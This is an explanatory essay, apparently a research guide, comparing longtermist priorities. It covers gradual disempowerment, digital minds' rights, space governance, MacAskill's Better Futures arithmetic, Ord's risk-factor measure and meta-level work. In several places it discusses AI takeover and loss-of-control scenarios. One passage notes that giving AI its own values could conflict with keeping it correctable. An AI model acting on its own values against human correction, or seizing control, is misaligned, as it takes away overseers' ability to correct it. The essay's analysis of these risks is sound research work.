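People can also lose power without anyone seizing it. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve loans because the system is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Rival banks have to follow or lose customers. Law firms, ministries and armies face similar pressure, and each handover makes sense to the people who decide on it.

As AI takes over more work, people lose the bargaining power that makes institutions respond to them. A strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need workers, and a government that doesn't need soldiers or taxes from wages has less reason to keep its citizens content. Forethought warns that even democracies could then become autocratic.

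The loss could be permanent because people would need their old bargaining power to reverse it. A company or country that took decisions back from AI would also fall behind those that did not.

International rules could slow the process by requiring humans to supervise tasks robots perform. Forethought also suggests giving citizens wide access to highly capable AI advisers, which could help them defend democratic institutions. National funds that own shares in AI companies could replace lost wages, but government payments would not give people a way to resist the government.

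A commenter named Sharmake considers this scenario coherent but very unlikely. It requires AI systems to remain very imperfectly aligned with human interests for a long time. Sharmake expects AI to speed up alignment research, so that systems would soon either take over outright or serve their operators almost perfectly. Either outcome would still leave everyone who doesn't control an AI system exposed, and Sharmake doesn't claim that most people would keep their power. The objection is mainly a reason to work on loss of control or power concentration instead.

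### The treatment of digital minds

Nobody knows whether AI systems have feelings or interests, or which future systems might. If some do, their treatment could matter enormously because there could be very many of them. Digital beings could copy themselves far faster than people can have children, and could survive where humans can't. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital.

The harm could begin with companies owning AI systems and profiting from their work, which gives the companies a reason not to ask whether the systems are owed anything. MacAskill expects companies to train AI not to demand rights. Customers and governments would then come to depend on the arrangement, much as earlier societies depended on slavery, and might write it into laws that AI enforces.

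Granting every right at once could also go wrong. If every digital being had a vote, digital voters would soon outnumber human ones and decide how society was run. Rights would affect other risks too. Forethought suggests that letting AI systems own property and earn money could weaken their motive to take over, but that giving them too much too early could make loss of control more likely.

Since the right answer is so unclear, MacAskill proposes that major new laws on AI rights should expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date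 would force a new decision, though not necessarily a better one, especially if the owners of AI had become more powerful by then.

AI companies can take smaller steps now. In 2025, Forethought urged other developers to follow Anthropic in hiring staff to work on AI welfare. It also called for more discussion of economic and political rights, because most of the debate had been about consciousness and suffering.

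### The governance of space

Space matters to this argument because it contains nearly all the resources anyone could ever use. The Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If AI made it possible to build factories and power stations in space very quickly, the first country or company to do so could outgrow all the others without fighting a war. It could then claim the far greater resources beyond the solar system.

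Such claims might last because little would be left for latecomers. MacAskill thinks the likely default is "seizers keepers", in which whoever arrives first keeps what they find.

He suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make claims beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Countries could also agree on limits that apply only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's, which would require them to give up little today. Lawyers could clarify which private uses of space resources break the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space.

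There may be little time to negotiate the rules once governments start to care. Forethought expects large-scale settlement to begin only a few years after people realise it is coming. But most of the people who would have to negotiate the rules seem to think rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. If they are right, other work is more urgent. MacAskill's case for acting now depends on an intelligence explosion.

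### The arithmetic of Better Futures

These four areas belong to a broader argument about the long-term future. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes between surviving, which means avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value, and flourishing, which means making the future better if humanity does survive. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, multiply the two:

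expected value of the future = S × F

S is humanity's chance of surviving this century. F is the average value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best future it could realistically achieve. An AI takeover that led to a worthless future would count as a failure to survive even if some humans lived through it.

MacAskill's example uses an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, which are close to his own views.

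| Change | S | F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | – |
| Make survival certain | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Make surviving futures slightly better | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Reach the best future if humanity survives | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Assume that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, its future will be 10% as valuable as the best possible one. Raising that 10% to 100% would then add 36 times as much value as making survival certain, and raising it to only 12.5% would add as much value as making survival certain. If the chance of survival were instead 95% and the future 5% as valuable as the best one, the ratio would rise from 36 to 361.

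In general, the ratio is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), so there is more to gain from flourishing whenever S is larger than F. But for someone who expected a 50% chance of survival followed by a future worth 80% of the best, making survival certain would add four times as much value as perfecting the future.

A large ratio doesn't show that one person should work on flourishing, because nobody can solve either problem completely. In MacAskill's example, one extra percentage point of F adds 0.008 to expected value, and one point of S adds 0.001. Survival is therefore the better choice for anyone who can raise S by more than eight times as many points as they could raise F.

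MacAskill thinks flourishing is more neglected than survival, since most people strongly want to stay alive and few worry about subtle moral mistakes in the distant future. But he thinks flourishing is probably harder to influence, and concludes only that the two are "in the same ballpark". He adds that a world that narrowly avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, so the futures that survival work saves may be worse than average.

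### Do most futures fall far short of the best?

The 10% figure is harder to accept once its meaning is clear. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define a future as worth 10% of the best if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts the figure should prefer a gamble with an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction to a guaranteed future of average value.

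That average future might look wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace, are free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others, and cause little animal suffering. They admit it isn't intuitively obvious that such a world would fall far short, but conclude that it probably could.

One reason is that people often fail to notice the great wrongs of their own time. Many societies accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, and today's farms make tens of billions of animals suffer each year. A future society could make an equally serious mistake even if everyone in it felt content. For example, it might fill the universe with simple, blissful minds, which would be a mistake if a good life also needs knowledge and friendship. Or it might devote vast resources to creating rich and varied lives when only happiness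 matters.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then model the value of the future as the product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a random value between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, while a future in the top 0.1% reaches about 0.48. The average is only about a fifteenth of that because a low score on any factor lowers the whole product.

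The assumption of independence matters, since a wise society might do well on every factor at once. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth about a sixth of the best, which is more than twice the share in the independent case but still low. The model's estimates are low mainly because it multiplies the factors, which is itself a moral judgement. Someone who thinks great happiness can make up for a lack of diversity would add them instead, and the average future would then look much better.

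Size matters even more. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On that view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical, but they argue that most views that put a ceiling on value also make a near-best future hard to reach. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, for example, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it. The exceptions put a fairly low ceiling on the difference humanity can make, and let good things offset bad ones before applying it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that combination implausible, but many people may hold something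 like it, since they care a lot about whether their descendants live well and very little about how many galaxies those descendants fill. If such a person puts F at 50%, the ratio of 36 falls to 4.

The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat vast numbers of digital beings. If the average future were worse than extinction, raising the chance of survival or increasing humanity's power would make the expected outcome worse. MacAskill, though, counts preventing extreme suffering as work on flourishing, and accepts that it could be the top priority on some moral views.

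### Can anyone predictably improve the long run?

MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his argument. An action taken today has to make a change that is both lasting and good. The critic accepts that some events this century could have very lasting effects, but thinks MacAskill gives no evidence that anyone can tell which will be good. A space treaty signed now might block a better one that AI could help to write later. If people became immortal, old rulers might never leave office, or people might become much wiser over their longer lives.

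A questioner in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* doubts that anyone's actions could matter for millions of years and thinks newcomers have little chance of reaching positions where they could influence such decisions.

MacAskill's partial answer is to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully. He prefers this to aiming for a detailed ideal. Temporary laws and protections against coups fit this aim because they keep options open. Some of his other suggestions require more confidence about what is good. For instance, he would like developers to give AI systems good values of their own, so that the systems advise leaders well and might create something worthwhile even if they took over. But he accepts that this could conflict with making AI systems willing to let humans correct them,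 which would help prevent a takeover.

Doubts about predictions of the far future apply much more strongly to some proposals than to others. A rule that stops AI from helping with a coup would protect people alive today, regardless of what happens in a million years, whereas a clause about distant star systems would have almost no value unless it lasted long enough to affect the first settlers. People with these doubts can therefore support work on power concentration without prioritising space governance.

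Another reply is that alignment is the only problem to solve. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* expects near-optimal flourishing if people solve alignment, and universal death if they don't. This would be a strong reason to put loss of control first. However, it assumes that whoever controls well-behaved AI will use it well, and the worries about coups and digital minds are reasons to doubt that.

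The argument also gives more weight to catastrophic misuse. A pandemic that killed billions without causing extinction could destroy today's democracies, and Forethought suggests that the survivors might build a less trusting and cooperative culture. People who care mainly about the long-term future would then have a reason to prevent such a pandemic even if they were sure that humanity would recover.

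### Why MacAskill wants more people in these areas

*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, October 2025) turned this reasoning into career advice. MacAskill proposed a "third way" for effective altruism, helping society through the whole transition to AGI rather than fading away as AI safety grows or returning to its older focus on global health and animal welfare. His list of neglected areas includes the four above, as well as AI character, AI-driven persuasion and the use of AI to improve decision-making.

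He argued that, taken together, the areas outside technical alignment and biological risk matter at least as much as those two. He also thought a person who entered one of these other areas would generally do more good than an additional researcher in technical safety or safety-related governance. AI safety already had training fellowships and, at some companies, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares. There was almost no comparable route into work on AI rights or space governance.

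MacAskill's main caution was that these areas could not yet absorb many people, because they had few organisations to hire or train them. He expected a small number of people to do the early research and build the first organisations, while most pursued other careers and prepared to switch later. He compared the situation with work on AI takeover and biological risk around 2014. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside its traditional areas for now, rising to 30% or more.

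The commenter cb was more hesitant about sending people into such young fields, because newcomers would have few mentors and little feedback, and could easily achieve nothing or set a field off in a bad direction. cb added that the people best suited to this unstructured work would also be very useful in AI safety. MacAskill conceded that some of the areas might turn out to be "damp squibs", but he was confident that others would not.

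His advice also depends on timing. He accepted that work in the new areas would achieve less if AGI arrived within about three years. But he pointed out that a typical member of a student group is 20 and needs about three more years before contributing to AI safety, so people recruited in 2025 would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. By then it might be too late to influence alignment, but decisions about rights or the distribution of power could still be open.

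A very high chance of takeover weakens MacAskill's case but doesn't remove it. In the comments, he considered a 90% risk of takeover and a future worth half of the best possible if takeover is avoided, which gives an expected value of 5% of the best. Eliminating the risk of takeover would raise this to 50%, while making surviving futures perfect would raise it only to 10%. But halving both the risk and the shortfall in surviving futures would raise it to 41%, and he thought this would probably be easier than eliminating takeover risk completely.

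### Would these problems need a long pause?

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, replied that reducing one or more of these risks to an acceptable level may require a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades. Protecting digital minds may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for centuries. The economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power whatever anyone does. Defending people against AI persuasion may depend on understanding what makes philosophical reasoning reliable. Dai feared that a new movement would become attached to inadequate solutions, making it harder to build support for a pause.

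MacAskill, who also favours slowing down, answered that people should ask how much good their work is likely to do rather than whether it will solve a problem. He expects extra time to bring diminishing returns. Extending an intelligence explosion from six months to a year might be worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier.

Dai replied that returns may not diminish if several problems all need solutions. He illustrated this with the formula 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If x is the length of a pause in years and the result is the chance of solving one problem, that chance is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if success requires solving four independent problems, the chances are about 6%, 32% and 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

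MacAskill's own model supports Dai here. If the value of the future is a product of many factors, a serious failure in one can ruin the whole, and partial progress is worth less than it seems. But Dai's objection is strongest for digital minds, where nobody knows which systems can suffer. It is weaker for military AI, because armed forces can buy from several suppliers without solving any philosophical problem.

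### Does the list focus too much on individuals?

Another commenter, who works on gradual disempowerment, objected to how effective altruists tend to describe these problems. Many effective altruists judge actions by their consequences and think in terms of individuals, asking who holds power, which being suffers and whose rights need protection. This approach suits the study of coups, where a particular person or group seizes control, but it suits gradual disempowerment less well because power may pass to markets and bureaucracies that no individual directs.

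Digital minds raise a similar difficulty. If a thousand copies of an AI system share the same memories and then start to diverge, it is unclear whether they are one individual or a thousand, and so how many votes they should have or how much they should be paid. A researcher who begins by asking what each individual is owed may already have assumed how many individuals there are. The commenter also wanted more attention to how AI will affect the development of human culture.

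The commenter would refuse to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers tended to judge actions by their consequences, because even reasonable people who share blind spots could distort a small field. MacAskill replied to a related concern from Dai by saying that many different groups should ideally work on these issues, but almost nobody was. Both points favour recruiting historians, lawyers and anthropologists as well as effective altruists, particularly for gradual disempowerment, where researchers need to understand how institutions change when nobody is in charge.

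## The case for working on risk factors

People who favour work on risk factors think it can do more good than work on any single harm, because one background condition often affects several harms at once. Suppose a diplomat persuades two governments to warn each other before either trains a very powerful AI model. If both governments then feel less need to hurry, developers may test their models for longer and guard them better against theft, and legislators may have time to decide who should control the models.

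### How Ord measures a risk factor

In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explains his measure by imagining a button that rules out war between great powers. As a formula, a risk factor's contribution to existential risk over the coming century is:

contribution = P(catastrophe with the factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe with the factor at its lowest level)

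For great-power war, the present level is the chance of war as things stand, and the lowest level is no chance at all.

Ord estimates that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He puts the existential risk from climate change at about one in a thousand, and thinks the risk from asteroids is far below 1%. By his figures, great-power war contributes about 17 times as much existential risk as climate change, even though he doesn't treat such a war as an existential catastrophe in itself.

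Ord uses this comparison to criticise effective altruists, who tend to admire someone who works on asteroids but regard someone who tries to calm tensions between China and the United States as an outsider. The figure of a tenth is his personal judgement, so it can't show which of two similar causes is bigger. But asteroids would be the bigger cause only if that figure were far too high.

A risk factor can contribute this much without being the main cause of any single risk. In the invented example below, distrust between governments accounts for a quarter of each of four otherwise independent direct risks.

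| Direct risk | Chance now | Chance without the distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6% | 4.5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 2.25% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 3% | 2.25% |
| Nuclear war that ends civilisation | 1% | 0.75% |
| At least one of the four | 12.4% | 9.4% |

Removing the distrust would reduce total risk by 3.0 percentage points. That is more than the 2.7 points from eliminating engineered pandemics, even though the distrust causes only a quarter of the pandemic risk. Eliminating loss of control would reduce total risk by more than either, at 5.6 points.

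Nobody has a button like Ord's. A factor's contribution is the largest reduction in risk that anyone could achieve by working on it, and most projects will achieve a tiny fraction of that.

### Why contributions cannot be added together

In an invented example, the chance of a race between AI developers is 70%, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with a race and 4% without one. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 4%, or 8.2%. Now suppose that researchers could make a technical advance that cut the risk by a third, with or without a race.

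| What changes | Chance of catastrophe | Percentage points saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | – |
| Diplomats prevent the race | 4.0% | 4.2 |
| Researchers make the technical advance | 5.5% | 2.7 |
| Both | 2.7% | 5.5 |

The separate reductions in risk from the two changes add up to 6.9 points, but making both changes reduces risk by only 5.5. The 1.4-point difference is the risk of catastrophes that either change alone would have prevented. Once diplomats have prevented the race, less risk remains for the technical advance to remove, so it reduces risk by only 1.3 points instead of 2.7.

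Ord makes the same point about his imaginary buttons. Once someone has pressed one, the next has less effect than it would have had if pressed first. The contributions of different risks and risk factors can therefore add up to more than the total risk. A donor choosing between the two projects can still compare 4.2 with 2.7, but a foundation that funds both would count 1.4 points twice if it added the figures to work out what it had achieved.

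In the same example, a campaign against racing would have to lower the chance of a race from 70% to about 24% to match the technical advance. Each percentage point off the chance of a race reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 0.06 percentage points, so lowering it to 65% would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 points. The technical work could easily be the better project, even though the race contributes more to the risk.

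Overlap can also come from the way dangers cluster. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list of challenges to Ord's chapter comparing existential risks, he expects most pairs of risks to have some positive correlation, meaning that futures with one danger are more likely to contain the other. He recommends calculating the total under three extreme assumptions to see how much the answer changes. For two catastrophes that each have an invented 10% chance, the results are:

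| How the two catastrophes are related | Chance of at least one | Saved by preventing only one |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 19% | 9 points |
| They always occur in the same futures | 10% | None |
| They never occur in the same future | 20% | 10 points |

If both catastrophes happen only in futures where governments have stopped cooperating, preventing one achieves nothing, because the other still happens. Restoring cooperation would prevent both, so strong correlation favours work on whatever the dangers have in common. The critics ask whether anyone can estimate these correlations reliably, and there's little reason to think anyone can for dangers that have never occurred. Ord's three calculations at least show whether a decision depends on how strong the correlation is.

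### Harms that no single developer can prevent

After an accident, investigators usually look for a faulty part or a careless person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that this approach misses structural risks, which come from how AI changes its surroundings.

For example, three developers might each plan six months of safety tests. Each fears that a rival will release its model first, so all three cut their tests to three months. No system has malfunctioned yet, and nobody wants to cause harm. If one developer goes back to six months, it loses customers and the other two keep their shorter tests. A rule that applied to all three could restore the longer tests without any of them losing customers to the others.

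This is a reason to work on the conditions that developers face as well as on their products. Better testing methods would still help, since developers might find the same faults in three months instead of six. But a developer under enough pressure could use the time saved to release its model even earlier.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe three perspectives that Dafoe uses to think about AI governance. The first concerns AI systems far more intelligent than people, the second treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine, and the third looks at what happens when many AI systems interact across the world. Someone who thinks mainly about a single superintelligent system will ask how to control it, while someone who compares AI to electricity will ask how economies and armies will reorganise around it. The perspectives are compatible, since a race between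 countries could lead somebody to build an uncontrollable system.

### Protection against dangers nobody has foreseen

People can only work on a direct risk if somebody has thought of that risk. Ord points out that people feared from 1945 that nuclear weapons might end humanity, but nobody described nuclear winter until 1982 or 1983. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists came to the idea partly by studying other planets' atmospheres, including dust storms on Mars. Ord thinks they could easily have missed it.

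Working on a risk factor can reduce dangers that nobody has identified yet. A diplomat who helped to prevent a nuclear war in 1962 also helped to prevent a nuclear winter. Nobody could have worked on nuclear winter specifically at the time, because the danger was not identified until 20 years later. Lists of the dangers from advanced AI probably omit some dangers too, because researchers have had little experience of the technology.

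Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction. A security factor that cut a hazard's chance of getting through each layer by a fifth would reduce the risk of extinction from that hazard by almost half, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. Competent government might have this effect on many hazards, including some that nobody has named.

Strengthening a layer of defence only protects against hazards that have to pass through it. Trust between governments would help against a virus that spreads across borders, but might do nothing about a fault in an AI system that every country had already installed. General defences are also likely to be weaker against a known danger than defences designed for it. They make most sense as insurance, alongside direct work on dangers people already understand.

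### Present-day AI as a risk factor

Most arguments about existential risk from AI involve systems at least as capable as people. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that much weaker systems could also contribute to this risk, by changing who has power over whom and by damaging the information people rely on. They look at power in three relationships.

The mere belief that states are in an arms race can increase risk, even if neither side was racing to begin with. Some American officials and commentators argue that the United States would build better values into AI than China would, and so must develop it first. Whether or not they are right, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that this argument could lead to an "AI cold war" that makes fighting more likely and diverts money from other existential risks.

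Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that large technology firms can resist regulation by states. In February 2021, the Australian government proposed that platforms should pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. A company that could put this much pressure on a government over news might also do so over a safety law. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that a state and a company could race each other to develop AI and neglect safety, though they think such a race is unlikely to lead directly to armed conflict.

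The main concern between states and citizens is surveillance. Facial recognition and crime-prediction software give governments more knowledge of people's lives and more power over them. This could matter for existential risk if it helped a dictatorship find and silence every opponent, since a permanent dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe.

Researchers have documented the early steps in these routes, the spread of surveillance and the rivalry over AI, but the later steps to catastrophe are hypotheses. As an invented example, if three more steps were needed and each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three happening would be 12.5%. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that present-day AI could be a risk factor, but not how much it adds to the risk.

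The argument for working on risk factors gives policymakers a reason to act before anyone builds human-level AI. It also removes a common excuse for ignoring existential risk, since people who doubt that such systems will ever exist can still worry about how today's AI affects relations between nuclear powers.

### Catastrophes that build up from smaller harms

Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single event, "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and sets out an alternative, the accumulative view, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A stronger society might have survived the same shock.

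Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance, such as an error in one AI model, spreads to other systems that rely on the model and grows as each builds on the mistakes of the last. If the damage passes a critical threshold, the whole network changes abruptly. Something similar already happens in power grids when one station fails and overloads others.

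To show how this could happen across a whole society, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040:

- Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible.
- Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.
- Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
- People censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching them.
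- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them.

A well-run country might cope with any one of these problems. Together they could be much worse, because each can make the others harder to solve. For example, a government can't easily organise the response to a blackout if nobody believes its announcements.

The argument depends on whether repairs keep pace with the damage from AI, however small each harm is. In a simple invented model, a society begins with 100 units of resilience and collapses if a shock is larger than the amount it has left. Harms from AI remove six units a year and repairs restore five, so the society loses one unit a year. It would survive a 50-unit shock in the first year, but the same shock would destroy it after a little more than 50 years. If repairs restored six units a year, resilience would stay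 at 100 and the shock would never be fatal.

If this is how AI could cause a catastrophe, there may be no single direct risk to work on. Each harm would be a risk factor for the rest, and the best project might be one that speeds up repair, such as helping workers retrain or giving people reliable ways to check whether a video is real.

Working on risk factors would also bring together AI ethicists and people concerned about existential risk, who often disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher who left Google to warn about existential risk, said in 2023 that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics, were different from his and not as "existentially serious". On Kasirzadeh's account, some of the problems that concern AI ethicists could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but only those that could have serious effects across a whole society.

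The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the hardest to defend. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI harms with the build-up of greenhouse gases, but Ord thinks climate change is unlikely to cause a permanent collapse. He looked at models with up to about 20 degrees of warming and still found large habitable areas. He expects warming on that scale to be terrible, but knows of no plausible way it would cause extinction or an irrecoverable collapse. His one-in-a-thousand estimate of that risk comes mainly from the possibility that the models are missing something.

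Kasirzadeh could reply that AI might damage the institutions people need for recovery, whereas climate change mostly damages land and crops. That is plausible, but the 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it and no values for the critical thresholds. The scenario is a good reason to watch how harms interact, but a much weaker reason to believe that accumulated harms are as likely as a sudden loss of control to end in an existential catastrophe.

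Gradual disempowerment also develops slowly, but it doesn't require society to collapse. The economy and public services could keep working while people lost all influence over their society. Measures that keep society stable would help to prevent the catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes, but might do nothing to stop humans from losing power.

### Resilience instead of prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar practical conclusion from much less alarming premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and doubt that a system will suddenly seize control. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. If harms arrive slowly enough for people to respond, a society that quickly notices and corrects its mistakes doesn't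 need to predict each one.

Another argument for resilience doesn't depend on how fast AI develops. The critics of Ord's chapter suggest that when people are very unsure which disasters are coming, they should rely less on estimates of each risk and more on resilience and on spreading their efforts. They take this idea from *The Black Swan*, Nassim Taleb's book about rare, unforeseen events. A hospital with its own generator, for example, can keep working whether a storm, a cyberattack or a faulty AI system has cut the power.

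Resilience can't help people who never get a chance to recover. The invented pandemic in the explanation of defence in depth had a 0.1% chance of ending in extinction. Halving the chance that survivors fail to recover would lower that risk by 0.05 percentage points. But if an AI takeover had a 2% chance of happening and humans could never reverse it, better recovery plans wouldn't lower the risk at all, while reducing the chance of takeover by just a fortieth would lower it by the same 0.05 points.

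Someone who puts the chance of a sudden takeover near zero can therefore prioritise resilience and pay little attention to AI control, but someone who puts it at 10% should give control more attention, even if they agree with everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about ordinary harms. The two sides mostly disagree about what AI systems will be able to do and how soon, and better evidence about risk factors won't resolve that.

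### Is every direct risk also a risk factor?

A sceptic might say that direct risks and risk factors can't be cleanly separated. Ord writes that many disasters short of an existential catastrophe would leave humanity more vulnerable to the next one, which makes them risk factors too. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines the term even more broadly, as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, so loss of control counts as much as a race does.

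The word "risk" adds to the confusion. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four common meanings: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Someone who calls racing "a risk" probably means a cause, while someone who calls a takeover "a risk" means an event. They may seem to disagree about which is the real danger when they are describing different steps in the same chain of events.

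The sceptic concludes that people should simply ask how much each project would reduce the total probability of catastrophe. This is the right rule for the final decision for anyone whose only aim is to prevent catastrophe. Ord's measure relies on the same idea, and he considers it an advantage that the measure puts risks and risk factors on one scale.

The categories are still useful before the final decision, because different kinds of project can fail in different places. A project to contain dangerous AI systems has to produce a method that works and persuade developers to use it. A project to prevent a race has to change the chance of a race, and the race has to affect the chance of catastrophe. In the earlier example, its benefit is a product:

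points saved = (fall in the chance of a race) × (catastrophe risk with a race − catastrophe risk without one)

If the campaign lowers the chance of a race by five percentage points, and a race would raise the risk by six points, the campaign reduces the risk by 0.3 points. If either number is zero, so is the reduction. A funder who has classed the project as work on a risk factor knows to ask for evidence of both numbers, and a successful summit would be evidence only of the first. The second could even be negative if slowing the leading developers let a more reckless one catch up.

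The categories also help with planning. A list of only direct risks would leave out distrust between governments, because distrust doesn't kill anyone directly. If the list also included risk factors but didn't label them, it would encourage people to add up overlapping contributions to the total risk. The labels also help with hiring, since a project to detect new viruses needs biologists and a project to prevent a race needs people who understand governments and companies.

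An issue that is both a direct risk and a risk factor, such as power concentration, causes little trouble as long as the planner lists each route to harm only once.

### What critics of Ord's chapter want to know

Ord's simple method for finding risk factors is to look for things that put humanity under stress or make it harder to take good decisions. His examples include economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. He adds that even the threat of such events could cause panic or discord. The critics question whether these stressors are so easy to identify, and whether anyone can rank them reliably. They think his chapter barely addresses either question, or whether people can do much about the factors.

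They also say that the chapter gives little or no support for its claims about particular factors, including great-power war, though they accept that some of these claims are intuitively plausible or may have support elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it weakens the concept of a risk factor less, because a factor can contribute to risk even if its contribution is badly estimated.

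The critics also question Ord's proposal that, when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should spend on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. They suggest it might be better to spend some of the money on finding out which risks people can reduce. The rule is also difficult to apply to risk factors, because their contributions overlap. An analyst who lists "races between companies", "races between countries" and "distrust between governments" as three factors could give each a large share of the budget, although they account for much of the same risk.

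The critics also ask whether existential risk should be the only consideration. Many people care about wars and pandemics that humanity would survive, and for them the case for working on risk factors may be stronger than Ord's figures suggest. A project that prevents a great-power war could save millions of lives even if the war would not have led to extinction. Education and prosperity, which Ord thinks may also be security factors, benefit people whether or not they reduce existential risk. People who doubt all estimates of existential risk can still support such work for these benefits.

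Those ordinary benefits are also why so many people already work on peace and education. Ord calls his own idea "a dangerous observation" because he fears that people who care about existential risk will use it to justify general work on things everyone already considers important, and will give up neglected work on particular risks where they could achieve more. Suppose great-power war contributes ten times as much risk as some neglected danger, but 1,000 times as many people work on it. If progress becomes harder in proportion to the effort already made, as 80,000 Hours suggests, a newcomer would do 100 times as much good by working on the neglected danger. These figures are invented too, but they show that one person can sometimes do more good by working on a smaller source of risk.

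Ord's book therefore gives less support to work on risk factors than his measure might suggest. He favours targeted projects over broad ones because they are more neglected, and thinks individuals and small groups will usually do best by concentrating on a single risk. But projects that address risk factors can be neglected too. Thousands of diplomats work on relations between the United States and China, but probably far fewer know enough about AI to draft the agreement on advance warnings that the two governments would need.

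## The case for meta-level work

If too few diplomats know enough about AI to draft an agreement between the United States and China, someone has to notice the shortage and train more. Neither step lowers the risk until the diplomats use their training. People who favour meta-level work accept this delay because they think one person's effort can improve the work of many others.

### Four kinds of meta-level work

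Meta-level work takes four main forms, each of which reduces risk in a different way:

- Research on priorities compares problems, and projects within them, to find where extra effort would do most good. It helps if workers and donors then move to better projects.
- Recruitment and training bring people into the field and prepare them for its jobs. For example, a fellowship might pair a physics graduate with an experienced safety researcher for three months. It helps if the graduate goes on to do useful work that nobody else would have done.
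- Tools for reasoning and decisions help people to judge evidence. An AI system might estimate how likely an event is, or check a minister's briefing against its sources. It helps if the minister then makes fewer mistakes.
- Fair procedures settle who takes part in a collective decision and how others can challenge it. Governments might agree in advance on how they will decide who controls an automated army. This helps if they keep to the procedure when events move quickly.

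Better tools and fair procedures are also security factors once people use them, because they make many kinds of catastrophe less likely. A government that judges evidence well is more likely to act on a warning about a virus or an unsafe AI system. A procedure that guarantees rival countries a say in how the world uses advanced AI gives each country less reason to race.

### What a better ranking is worth

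80,000 Hours estimates that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact more than a hundredfold. If so, research that persuades even a few people to switch to a better problem could do far more good than the researcher could by working on a problem directly.

In an invented example, 100 people each do one unit of good a year. A researcher spends a year looking for a better problem and has a 10% chance of finding one. If she does, 20 of the 100 people will move to it.

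expected gain per year = chance of finding a better problem × people who move × extra good each of them does

If each person does 100 times as much good on the new problem, the expected gain is 198 units a year. If each does ten times as much, it is 18 units a year. But if each does only 20% more, the gain is 0.4 units a year, and the research takes two and a half years to do as much good as the researcher could have done in one year of direct work.

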